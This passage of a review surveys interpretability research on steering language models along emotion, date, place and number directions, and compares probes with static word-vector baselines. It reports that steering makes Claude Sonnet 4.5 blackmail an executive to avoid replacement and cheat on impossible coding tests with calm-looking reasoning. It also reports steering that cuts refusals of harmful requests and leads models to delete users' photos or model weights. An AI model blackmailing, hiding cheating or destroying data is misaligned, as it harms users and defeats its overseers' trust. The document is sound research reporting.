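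### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion vectors can change what a model does as well as the tone of its text. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors they had derived from stories. They give steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the hidden states at the steered layer, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the average hidden state.

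In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices were converted into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Without steering, an activity's score correlated at 0.71 with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with how strongly it activated "hostile". Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's original correlation with preference was a good predictor of the effect of steering with it, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two.

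Other tests involved harmful behaviour. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a blackmail rate of 22% without steering for an early, unreleased version of the model. Adding the "desperate" vector at strength 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering the opposite way brought it to 0%.

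A similar pattern appeared on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Raising the steering strength on the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The model's written reasoning could stay calm and methodical while it cheated, with no sign of the change.

The effects did not always increase with steering strength. Adding the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, but the rate fell at higher strengths because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so how pleasant an emotion is can't by itself explain the results. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher.

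*World Properties without World Models* showed that emotions can also be decoded from stories using averages of static word vectors, which suggests that decoding alone is weak evidence about the model. Steering is stronger evidence, because word averages have no behaviour to change and so can't reproduce it.

### Steering along valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along valence and arousal axes they had fitted to 27 emotions. On 130 emotionally neutral prompts, they added a vector to every token at every layer and had a separate model rate the output's valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Steering valence up raised its rating by 0.75, and steering it down lowered the rating by 0.73. Steering arousal up raised its rating by 0.50 and steering it down lowered the rating by 0.16, with little effect on valence. However, steering valence in either direction also raised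 arousal.

Steering along the same axes changed how often the model refused requests. On a benchmark of harmful requests, moderately raising arousal cut refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, and lowering it by the same amount raised them to 93.5%. Steering along random directions changed refusal rates by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues found evidence that vocabulary explains this result, so it need not mean that the model uses emotional arousal to decide whether to refuse. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie in a different part of the valence–arousal plane from words that open helpful answers, such as "Here". Steering therefore makes some opening words more probable, and the rest of the answer follows from them. In an unsteered model, "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in no helpful answers.

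To test whether steering along the arousal direction changes refusals through the words that begin them, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 such tokens at their values from the start of the answer, so the model could no longer raise or lower them as it wrote. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0% without any steering, and from 90.0% to 44.0% with arousal lowered slightly. Freezing 21 random tokens changed nothing. The words clearly matter, although Sun and colleagues don't rule out other routes. Steering can thus change a behaviour because the direction overlaps with the words that begin it, even if the property the direction is named for plays no part in the model's ordinary choice.

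### Side effects and incoherent output

Strong steering can move hidden states to values that the model never produces by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abnormal output stayed below 2% at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, the highest strength that Sun and colleagues report, it reached 29% to 71% for arousal and 84% to 94% for negative valence. The largest effects come from that range, including a drop in refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, some of which may reflect abnormal output. The effects at 0.30 and below are easier to interpret.

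The usable range of strengths also varies between models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B needed strengths about seven times greater for comparable effects, and even at those strengths the 14B model produced abnormal output less than 1% of the time.

Weak steering can leave general ability almost intact. In Llama, accuracy on mathematics problems stayed within 1% of normal up to a steering strength of 0.10. Tests of general ability can still miss damage to related tasks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) steered models to rely on the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Accuracy improved on those prompts, and scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady. But when the prompt contained irrelevant or misleading passages, every steering method made the models significantly less accurate, because they relied on those passages too. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language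 Models* (2025), a survey, reports losses of up to 15% to 20% on a benchmark of conversational ability, and output close to random guessing when vectors were very large.

An average score can also hide harm from steering when gains on other problems offset it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore counts the problems where steering makes the next correct step reachable separately from those where it makes that step unreachable.

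### Adding, removing and failing to move

Adding a direction tests whether it can influence the model's answer, and removing it tests whether the model needs something along that direction to do the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) points out that neither test shows how many dimensions the mechanism occupies. For a yes-or-no property, removing a single direction can be enough to make any linear probe fail, whether the model's mechanism has one dimension or eight.

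That paper steered Qwen2-7B-Instruct along a correctness direction on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. Two controls, random directions and directions at right angles to the learned one, changed the error rate by 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points respectively. Controls like these show that an effect is specific to a direction but not what the direction represents, since the likely-text direction in Llama-2 would pass the same test.

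A failed intervention is equally easy to misinterpret. Jayabahu steered a model trained to mislead rivals, using a direction that recovered the true answer perfectly from the model's hidden states. But the model never told the truth in 1,000 conversations with rivals at each small steering strength, so with 95% confidence, steering raised the rate of truthful answers by less than 0.3 percentage points.

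The true answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no, so one fixed push might have helped in half the conversations and hurt in the other half. Jayabahu therefore also tried choosing the sign of the push based on the true answer, which a real lie detector could not do. In the conversations where the true answer was no, neither sign had any effect. But the unsteered model told the truth 0% of the time, so the experiment could detect only an increase, and larger doses might have produced one. The result shows that a perfectly decodable direction can have no measurable influence at the doses tested. The model may still use the information in some other way.

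## Interventions on date, place and number directions

Interventions on numeric properties can test whether a larger shift along a direction produces a larger change in the answer, and in the right order. This is possible because a year or a sum can change by any amount, while a true-or-false answer can only flip.

### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui ran this test on Llama-2-13B, using the directions they had found by partial least squares. The procedure has four steps.

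1. Ask "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and add "One word answer only."
2. Take one component u and multiply it by an edit weight α. The weights run in 80 steps from the lowest to the highest value that the training examples reach along u.
3. Add αu to the hidden states of up to four tokens (the last token of the name, two before it and one after it) in five neighbouring layers, centred 30% of the way through the model.
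4. Record the year in each answer and compute the rank correlation between the weights and the years.

They edited five layers because later layers can partly undo an edit to a single layer. They chose which layers and tokens to edit with a quick search on birth years in Llama-2-7B and kept the same setting for every other property, so a different setting may work better for those properties.

The table shows the year the model gave for three of the components, with the weights rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Popper was born in 1902.

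| Edit weight | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1955 | 1968 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The answered years move in both directions, but in jumps separated by plateaus. Along component 1, the answer drops from 1883 to 1619 between weights of −0.3 and −0.4, stays there, and then rises to 1888 at −0.8. Component 1 varies most closely with birth year, but component 5 changes the answer in a more orderly way. So how well a component predicts is a poor guide to how well it steers, as was also the case for truth directions in Llama-2.

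Rank correlation can also be high when edits fail in one direction or produce implausible answers. Component 2 scores 0.87 although subtracting it never changes the answer. For the population of Zittau, a small German town, the rank correlation is 0.98, but the unedited answer is 40,000 and the edited answers include 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that these are roughly the populations of China and of the Earth, which occur often in text. The edit seems to push the model toward larger numbers, and the model then outputs a common one.

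Across 100 held-out people or places per property, the paper reports average correlations of 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation, the hardest property to predict from hidden states, was among the easiest to steer. The figures for population and longitude are hard to reconcile with the paper's average of 0.85 ± 0.07 for the same model, and they may come from a different calculation. Tests on Llama-2-7B, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B led to similar conclusions.

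### Side effects on other properties

Applying a birth-year direction should change the model's answers about birth years but not unrelated answers. To test this, Heinzerling and Inui applied each property's direction while asking about the other properties, and computed the same rank correlation.

| Model | Mean effect on the targeted property | Mean effect on other properties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
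| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, each direction changes its own property only slightly more effectively than it changes the others. This may be because the directions share a component that means "larger" or "smaller", which the model converts into a year, a height or a number of people depending on the question. The 13B model may combine such a component with others specific to each property.

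Some side effects of these edits may be correct. Someone born 50 years later probably died later, so a birth-year edit should also move the year of death, and it does, with a correlation of 0.68. Similarly, edits to elevation or latitude could correctly change population, since places at high elevations tend to have fewer inhabitants and more people live in the northern hemisphere than in the southern.

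Real links of this kind can explain some pairs but probably not the average. Towns have no birth year, so no real link explains why pushing along the birth-year direction would raise a town's stated population. The links also differ in sign. A push towards higher elevation should lower the stated population if the effect reflects real links, and raise it if the direction only represents "larger". If the paper averaged signed correlations, a mean above 0.5 is evidence for the shared component.

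The size of the side effects is less certain, because rank correlation gives the same score whether each step of an edit moves the year of death by one year or by a century. A comparison with random directions would also show how much of the side effect any large change to the activations would produce.

### How much a single direction changes

Emneby and colleagues swapped the component along one direction between people in Llama-2-7B, using the prompt "[name] was born in 19". They averaged the ten possible next digits, weighted by probability, to get an expected decade, and compared it with the true birth decade of the person who supplied the component.

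Measured as a typical distance rather than a squared error, the expected decade is about 3.7 decades from the target without an intervention and 2.5 after a swap along the best direction. That direction therefore affects the answer, but the swap leaves about half of the squared error. Some of the remaining error may come from the model's own mistakes about birth years, and the rest suggests that the model also stores the information elsewhere.

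The least-squares direction had no effect partly because people hardly differ along it, so a swap barely moves the hidden state.

### A neuron that shifts the decade

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on a neuron instead of a fitted direction. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book. They set the layer-19 neuron that tracks release dates to the same value on every token and raised that value step by step. In all three cases this changed the model's most likely next digit, and so the decade. They ran the same sweep on nine other neurons from that layer for comparison. The test was very small, with only three titles.

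They also set two time neurons and two place neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where this worsened next-token prediction the most.

| Neuron | Where the model lost most |
|---|---|
| Time, layer 18 | Titles of albums and singles, mostly from the early 1990s |
| Time, layer 19 | Mostly titles; two of the ten next tokens were digits of a year |
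| Place, layer 20 (no. 7573) | Climate codes, temperatures and a month |
| Place, layer 20 (no. 7423) | "Europe", in passages such as "one of the oldest cities in" |

The loss rose most, by 2.25, after the text "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth of its former value.

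These lists show the kinds of text for which each neuron matters, but they don't establish that the neurons represent time or position. The first place neuron could be tracking climate, which depends on latitude. The second could be tracking whether a place is in Europe, since a list of regions can look like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to shift dates by setting a neuron to a chosen value, but they did not try this with places.

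### Comparing two people or two places

Heinzerling and Inui asked whether the same directions would affect a model's answer to a question such as who was born earlier, which requires it to use two birth years without stating either. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

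They first removed people and places that the model had too little information about. They wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and fitted partial least squares to the hidden state at the end of each name. In Llama 3, five components predicted birth year, death year and latitude with an R squared above 0.8. To intervene, they added a multiple of the first component to the last token of the second name and did not change the first name. They scored the intervention by the share of answers that changed.

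In Llama 3, the component changed clearly more answers about births and deaths than a random direction did. The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because the model had already moved the information from the name to later tokens. In Mistral, the effect peaked around layer 11 and was gone by layer 16. In Qwen, it peaked twice, around layers 3 and 12, and also ended near layer 16.

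For latitude, the gap between the effects of editing the component and editing a random direction was smaller. With the best prompt, Llama 3 answered 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly, compared with about 75% for births and deaths. Guessing would give 50%. If the model can't compare latitudes, an edit has no comparison to disrupt, so the weak result doesn't show that the latitude direction is unused.

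The score counts every changed answer, including changes in the wrong direction. Moving Messi's birth later should only turn "no" into "yes", so a test of whether the edit shifts the date as intended would count changes in each direction separately. El-Shangiti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how much the results depend on the size of the edit.

### Places

*More than Correlation*, from 2023, contains the most direct attempt to edit a location. *More than Correlation* used GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and changed a city's hidden state h in small steps that reduce the error L of a coordinate probe:

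h ← h − ∂L/∂h

In the first test, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving the hidden states in earlier layers towards the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes made no difference. They then moved Tokyo's hidden states towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its prediction.

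The second test measured how accurately GPT-Neo predicted the next word after "[city] is located in the country of". Accuracy rose by 0.0018 after 80 steps towards the true coordinates and fell almost to zero after 80 steps away from them. The researchers suggest that the model was already near its best, so better coordinates could improve it only slightly.

The procedure could also produce this asymmetry. With a linear probe and squared error, each step multiplies the probe's error by a constant, which is below 1 when moving towards the target and above 1 when moving away. If the constants are 0.9 and 1.1, 80 steps towards the target shrink the error to 0.02% of its original size, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 2,000. A hidden state that far from normal would probably ruin any prediction, whatever the direction represents.

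The shift towards South America is better evidence because it is specific. But a probe built from separate country directions would also move Tokyo towards Argentina and Brazil, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents a map or just a list of countries.

Causal evidence is much thinner for places than for dates. The evidence for dates includes stated birth years that move in order, a neuron that changes the decade, swaps between people, comparisons in three newer models, and the direction in OLMo2-7B that switches tense. The evidence for places consists of a weak effect on stated longitude, an uncertain result for latitude comparisons, and small changes in GPT-Neo's predictions.

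*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports successfully steering a model's answers about where objects are in a described scene. The researchers added vectors for relations such as "left of" just before the model answered, and its answers changed to match, though less reliably for "in front of". The prompt describes these relations, whereas the model has to remember geography. An edit so close to the answer might simply make the word "left" more likely.

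### Numerals in a sum

For numbers written in the prompt, Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to add four-digit numbers and patched in hidden states from a run in which the first number was 9999. The table shows the results for 5678 + 1234 when they patched one digit at a time at layer 8.

| Patched digit | Model's answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
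| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

Each patch changes exactly one digit, even though a probe at the third digit of 1234 can read the value so far, 123. If the model used that value, replacing the hidden state there with its counterpart from 9999 should turn 1234 into 9994, but the patch turns it into 1294. The model therefore doesn't appear to use the running value for the sum. Patching words between the numbers had almost no effect, although probes could read the numbers there too.

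They then steered the answer by adding a vector at the last token in layers 14 to 19, along the weights of a probe for the model's own answer. The model gave a larger number than before on 73% of 1,000 questions, far more often than in the control that added no number direction. But any larger number counted as a success. On 2936 + 3519, the answer went from 6455 to 12515, while the same push in layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish. Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B that the same kind of push almost never produces a specific target number.

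### Straight pushes and curved paths

Adding a vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. If the values of a property lie along a curve, this takes the state off the curve, which could explain some of the jumps. For example, if the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.80 from every day, so it would not resemble any of them.

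*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared curved and straight paths between hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks involved weekdays, months, letters and ages, as in "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" The researchers averaged the hidden states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's hidden state with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between two answers.

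Probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours on the straight line, but passed through neighbouring answers in order on the curve. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the answers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar contrast when steering the mean of a distribution of numbers between 300 and 700. Straight-line steering pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while following a fitted curve kept them closer.

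The ordered result is partly built into the method, because the fitted curve passes close to the average for Wednesday between Tuesday and Thursday. In a second, less circular experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for hidden states that would make the output change in the natural order, and the states they found traced the same curve.

This doesn't yet explain the jumps in Popper's birth year. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where the curve may reflect how the model arranges possible answers. Heinzerling and Inui edited the model much earlier, at the name, where it is still recalling the fact. Repeating the birth-year edits along a fitted curve at that earlier stage would test whether the jumps come from editing along a straight line or from the way the model turns a date into digits.

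## What word statistics alone can decode

Intervening on a direction tests whether a model uses it. A separate check is to train the same probe on static word embeddings, which encode only word statistics, and see whether it works as well as it does on a language model's activations.

### Maps from newspapers and novels

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, compared the contexts in which the names of the 50 largest US cities appear in newspaper texts. They then used multidimensional scaling to place cities with similar contexts close together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. They repeated the finding with a simpler method that uses only how often words occur together. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports a similar result for the cities of Middle Earth in *The Lord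 of the Rings*, so the text only has to be consistent with a map, which can be fictional.

Gupta and colleagues (2015) and Konkol and colleagues (2017) used regression on word2vec vectors to predict the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities. In 2021, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared word2vec with five small language models on 3,527 cities. A linear probe on word2vec cut the average distance error by 50% relative to a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. For the language models, the reduction ranged from 36% for GPT-2 to 56% for the larger BERT, the only one to beat word2vec. Average errors were still 2,500 to 5,000 km.

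The waves that Karkada and colleagues predicted for calendar years should also appear for places, if the rate at which two places occur together depends only on the distance between them. A linear probe can read a rough position from the slowest waves, which are typically the strongest, and each faster wave adds detail. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends their proof to other symmetries, including one that relates major and minor chords.

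Word statistics can capture how names are arranged even when the names don't appear together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, the months kept their arrangement at moderate vector lengths, because many other words vary with the season and carry the same information. The evidence for cities is mixed. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional methods need city names to occur together, but that a method based on stored instances does not.

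### Averaged word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's names

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this check on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, world places and historical figures. Barenholtz kept their train-test split and ridge regression, but replaced Llama-2's hidden state with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. The table gives R squared on about 7,000 held-out names per dataset.

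| Source of the vectors | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Word averages reach roughly half to two-thirds of the language models' scores. An earlier version of the paper reported higher values, 0.71 to 0.87, according to *New Paper*, a notice from the author's laboratory, MPCR Lab. The current version drops a dataset of 272 cities that the earlier version included.

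The rest of Llama-2's score comes from its layers. Averaging the model's starting vectors over the tokens of a name gave R squared values of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the word embeddings. Llama-2's hidden states are longer than the word embeddings, but this explains little of the gap. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 on the coordinates after Barenholtz cut its hidden states to 300 numbers, the length of the word embeddings.

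Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name correlates with the place's position, to find what information a probe on word vectors might be using. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". The correlations reached 0.45. These are the strongest examples from 15,923 words, so some could be due to chance, but they show how a vector can indicate longitude when no nearby word states it.

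### One vector for each Wikipedia article

Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector, and it mixes in every other use of the words. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. That vector is trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles connected to it. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people. The table covers only those names and gives the median error and R squared.

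| Source of the vectors | Latitude, longitude | Median error | Year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

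On year of death, the article vectors match Llama-2-7B within the margin of error. On coordinates, they match Pythia-2.8B by R squared, although Pythia's median error is half as large. R squared is based on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it substantially even when most predictions are good. Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly, while the article vectors are moderately wrong about more of them. Llama-2-7B's median error is a third of the article vectors', a much larger difference than in R squared.

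The comparison also favours the article vectors because each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to work out from the text which one a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can carry this much information once the identity is known, not as a fair comparison with a transformer.

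### What knowing the country is worth

Barenholtz calculated the R squared of a predictor that is given only a place's country and guesses the average position of that country's places in the training data. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any language model in the study. A predictor given only the century of a person's death scores 1.00 after rounding. Sorting names into countries and centuries is therefore enough to get a high R squared on these datasets.

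To measure ordering within countries and centuries, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated the remainders. A predictor that only identifies the group scores zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude within countries, and 0.12 for year of death within centuries. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting.

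That conclusion is firmer for places than for dates, because a noisy timeline would also order people poorly within a century. Suppose that each prediction is the true value plus random error of the same size everywhere. If v is the share of the variance that lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

r = √( v / (v + (1 − R²)/R²) )

With v equal to 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death, this gives the values in the "expected" columns.

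| Source of the vectors | Latitude: observed, expected | Longitude: observed, expected | Year of death: observed, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.32 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35, 0.48 | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.12, 0.12 |

For dates, a noisy but continuous timeline would produce almost exactly the observed values, for both GloVe and Llama-2, so the weak ordering within centuries is not evidence that the models sort people into centuries. For places, every probe orders names within a country less well than an equally accurate noisy map would, which supports the idea that the probes rely on country membership.

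Llama-2's hidden states still contain more local geography than these probes extract. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained new probes on the remainder. The new probes could not predict coordinates overall, but their correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. An ordinary probe probably misses this local information because differences between countries dominate its training. Some of the information overlaps with word statistics, since removing the part that GloVe vectors could predict lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing random directions with the same variance barely changed them.

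### Leaving out a continent

When Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data, its neighbours usually remained. Barenholtz left out a whole continent, which removed most of the neighbours too.

Every representation failed this test, with R squared values below zero, which is worse than guessing the average position. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 on both coordinates when places were held out at random, but −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude on this test. Its median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees when the probe had trained on some places from every continent.

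Without the Americas in its training data, a probe has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside the range it was trained on. Ridge regression also spreads its weights over every cue that correlates with longitude in the training data, such as the local language, and some of those cues stop working on a new continent. So a global longitude direction could exist even though the probe fails. But the failure means that success on held-out cities is not evidence for such a direction.

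The probes did better on dates. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out one period at a time. For the three middle periods, Llama-2-7B's median errors ranged from 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 years for people held out at random. The errors rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. Over all five periods, R squared was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors. So the language models have some advantage on dates that word associations of this kind don't provide.

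The largest model in these comparisons is Llama-2-7B. Larger models might order places better within countries or generalize to a missing continent.

### Emotions in stories that never name them

Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude to write each emotion story without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym, so that the resulting vectors would reflect the concept and not the word. But the stories can still contain other words associated with the emotion. A story in which a man loses his job, his wife leaves him and he faces arrest contains many words that occur near "desperate" in other texts.

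The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote under the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each story, then computed a direction for each emotion with the same difference-in-means method that Sofroniew and colleagues used. On stories about new topics, the directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the embedding. They picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

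Barenholtz then built the directions from just the static vector of each emotion's name, without any stories, and the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.80. Much of what a probe learns from the stories is therefore already present in the vector for a single word, even though that word never occurs in the stories.

Stories written to satisfy a ban might be unusual, so Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered it by only about one point.

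These results don't measure how much a language model adds to word statistics, because Barenholtz didn't run one on the same stories. Averages of word vectors also can't reproduce the results of every test in the original study. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single quantity in a scenario and kept the wording almost constant. This barely changes the average, so a change in the activation of Claude's emotion vectors is better evidence of something beyond vocabulary.

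### Pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote sentences about five kinds of pain, from physical injury ("The knife slices into my finger") to humiliation, and five kinds of control sentences, including some about fear and other negative emotions. To find the direction, they subtracted the mean hidden state of the controls from that of the pain sentences, then removed the components that vary most among the controls. The direction separated pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on freely worded held-out sentences.

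Barenholtz repeated the analysis with averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. An independent review's keyword classifier reached 0.73, so word vectors close about half the gap between keywords and language models. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the directions from all 25 models could do so.

Word vectors also reproduced some of the evidence that the direction is specific to pain. In the language models, the pain direction's cosine with a direction for negative emotion was only 0.21, but the pain direction was built by subtracting control sentences that include negative emotion, which pushes the two directions apart. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.77. In the word vectors it rose similarly, from 0.14–0.23 to 0.71–0.76.

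In a later version of their paper, from October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with four static embeddings. They found similar AUROCs, 0.84 to 0.88, but argued that word vectors lack the direction's other properties, such as sensitivity to whose pain it is. They projected 420 short conversations onto each direction. In the language models, conversations in which a user mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on average than conversations in which a user describes their own suffering. In the four embeddings, the differences were 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44 standard deviations.

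The language models therefore track something that an average of word vectors does not, though it isn't necessarily pain. Averaging discards word order and grammar, so "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" have almost the same average. A model could produce part of the difference just by registering who is speaking to whom. When Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the projections rose only about half as far above those for neutral conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the conversation test doesn't distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever is currently speaking.

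Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models chose buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials with the pain direction added, and in 0% to 5% without it. Barenholtz's baseline isn't relevant to such steering results, or to the interventions on dates and numbers.

### Truth

Barenholtz's four cases did not include truth, but the same baseline would do poorly on it. A linear probe on an average of word vectors gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores. The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" together contain the same words as the false statements "Paris is in Spain" and "Madrid is in France". The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights, so no cut-off can place both true statements above both false ones.

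Garg ran a related control on Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. Accuracy was 46% on the city statements and 45% on their negations, where guessing gives 50%, but 97% to 99% on the number comparisons. Individual words help predict whether a "larger than" statement is true, since one containing "than ninety" is more likely to be false, even without knowing the first number. A high score for a probe trained and tested on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

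Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording cues learned from one dataset rarely help on another. The last two columns give the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Word and letter counts | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Spanish words, negated | 50% | 96% | 99% |
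| Cities | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Wording does not explain the probes' success in the first two rows. In the last row, the wording cues that indicate a true statement in one dataset indicate a false one in the other. The 13B model's probe reverses almost as completely between the datasets, as it would if it relied on whether the first number is larger.

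Wording accounts for more of the probes' performance in some related work. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophantic answers with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B, and the probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. Garg found a similar pattern for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat. In conversations written to reveal these attributes, word and letter counts predicted them with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the probes.

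Garg's counts contain no knowledge of the world, so they leave out associations between particular words, which could matter for truth. The dot product of a word vector and a context vector should be higher for "Paris" and "France" than for "Paris" and "Spain". A probe that used this product instead of an average could judge many plain city statements correctly, but neither Garg nor Barenholtz tested such a probe. It would get negated statements backwards, like the association signal that Marks and Tegmark suspected in Llama-2's early layers. The 96% to 99% accuracy on negated Spanish statements therefore requires at least a way to combine word associations with "not".

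## Models trained on text with a known structure

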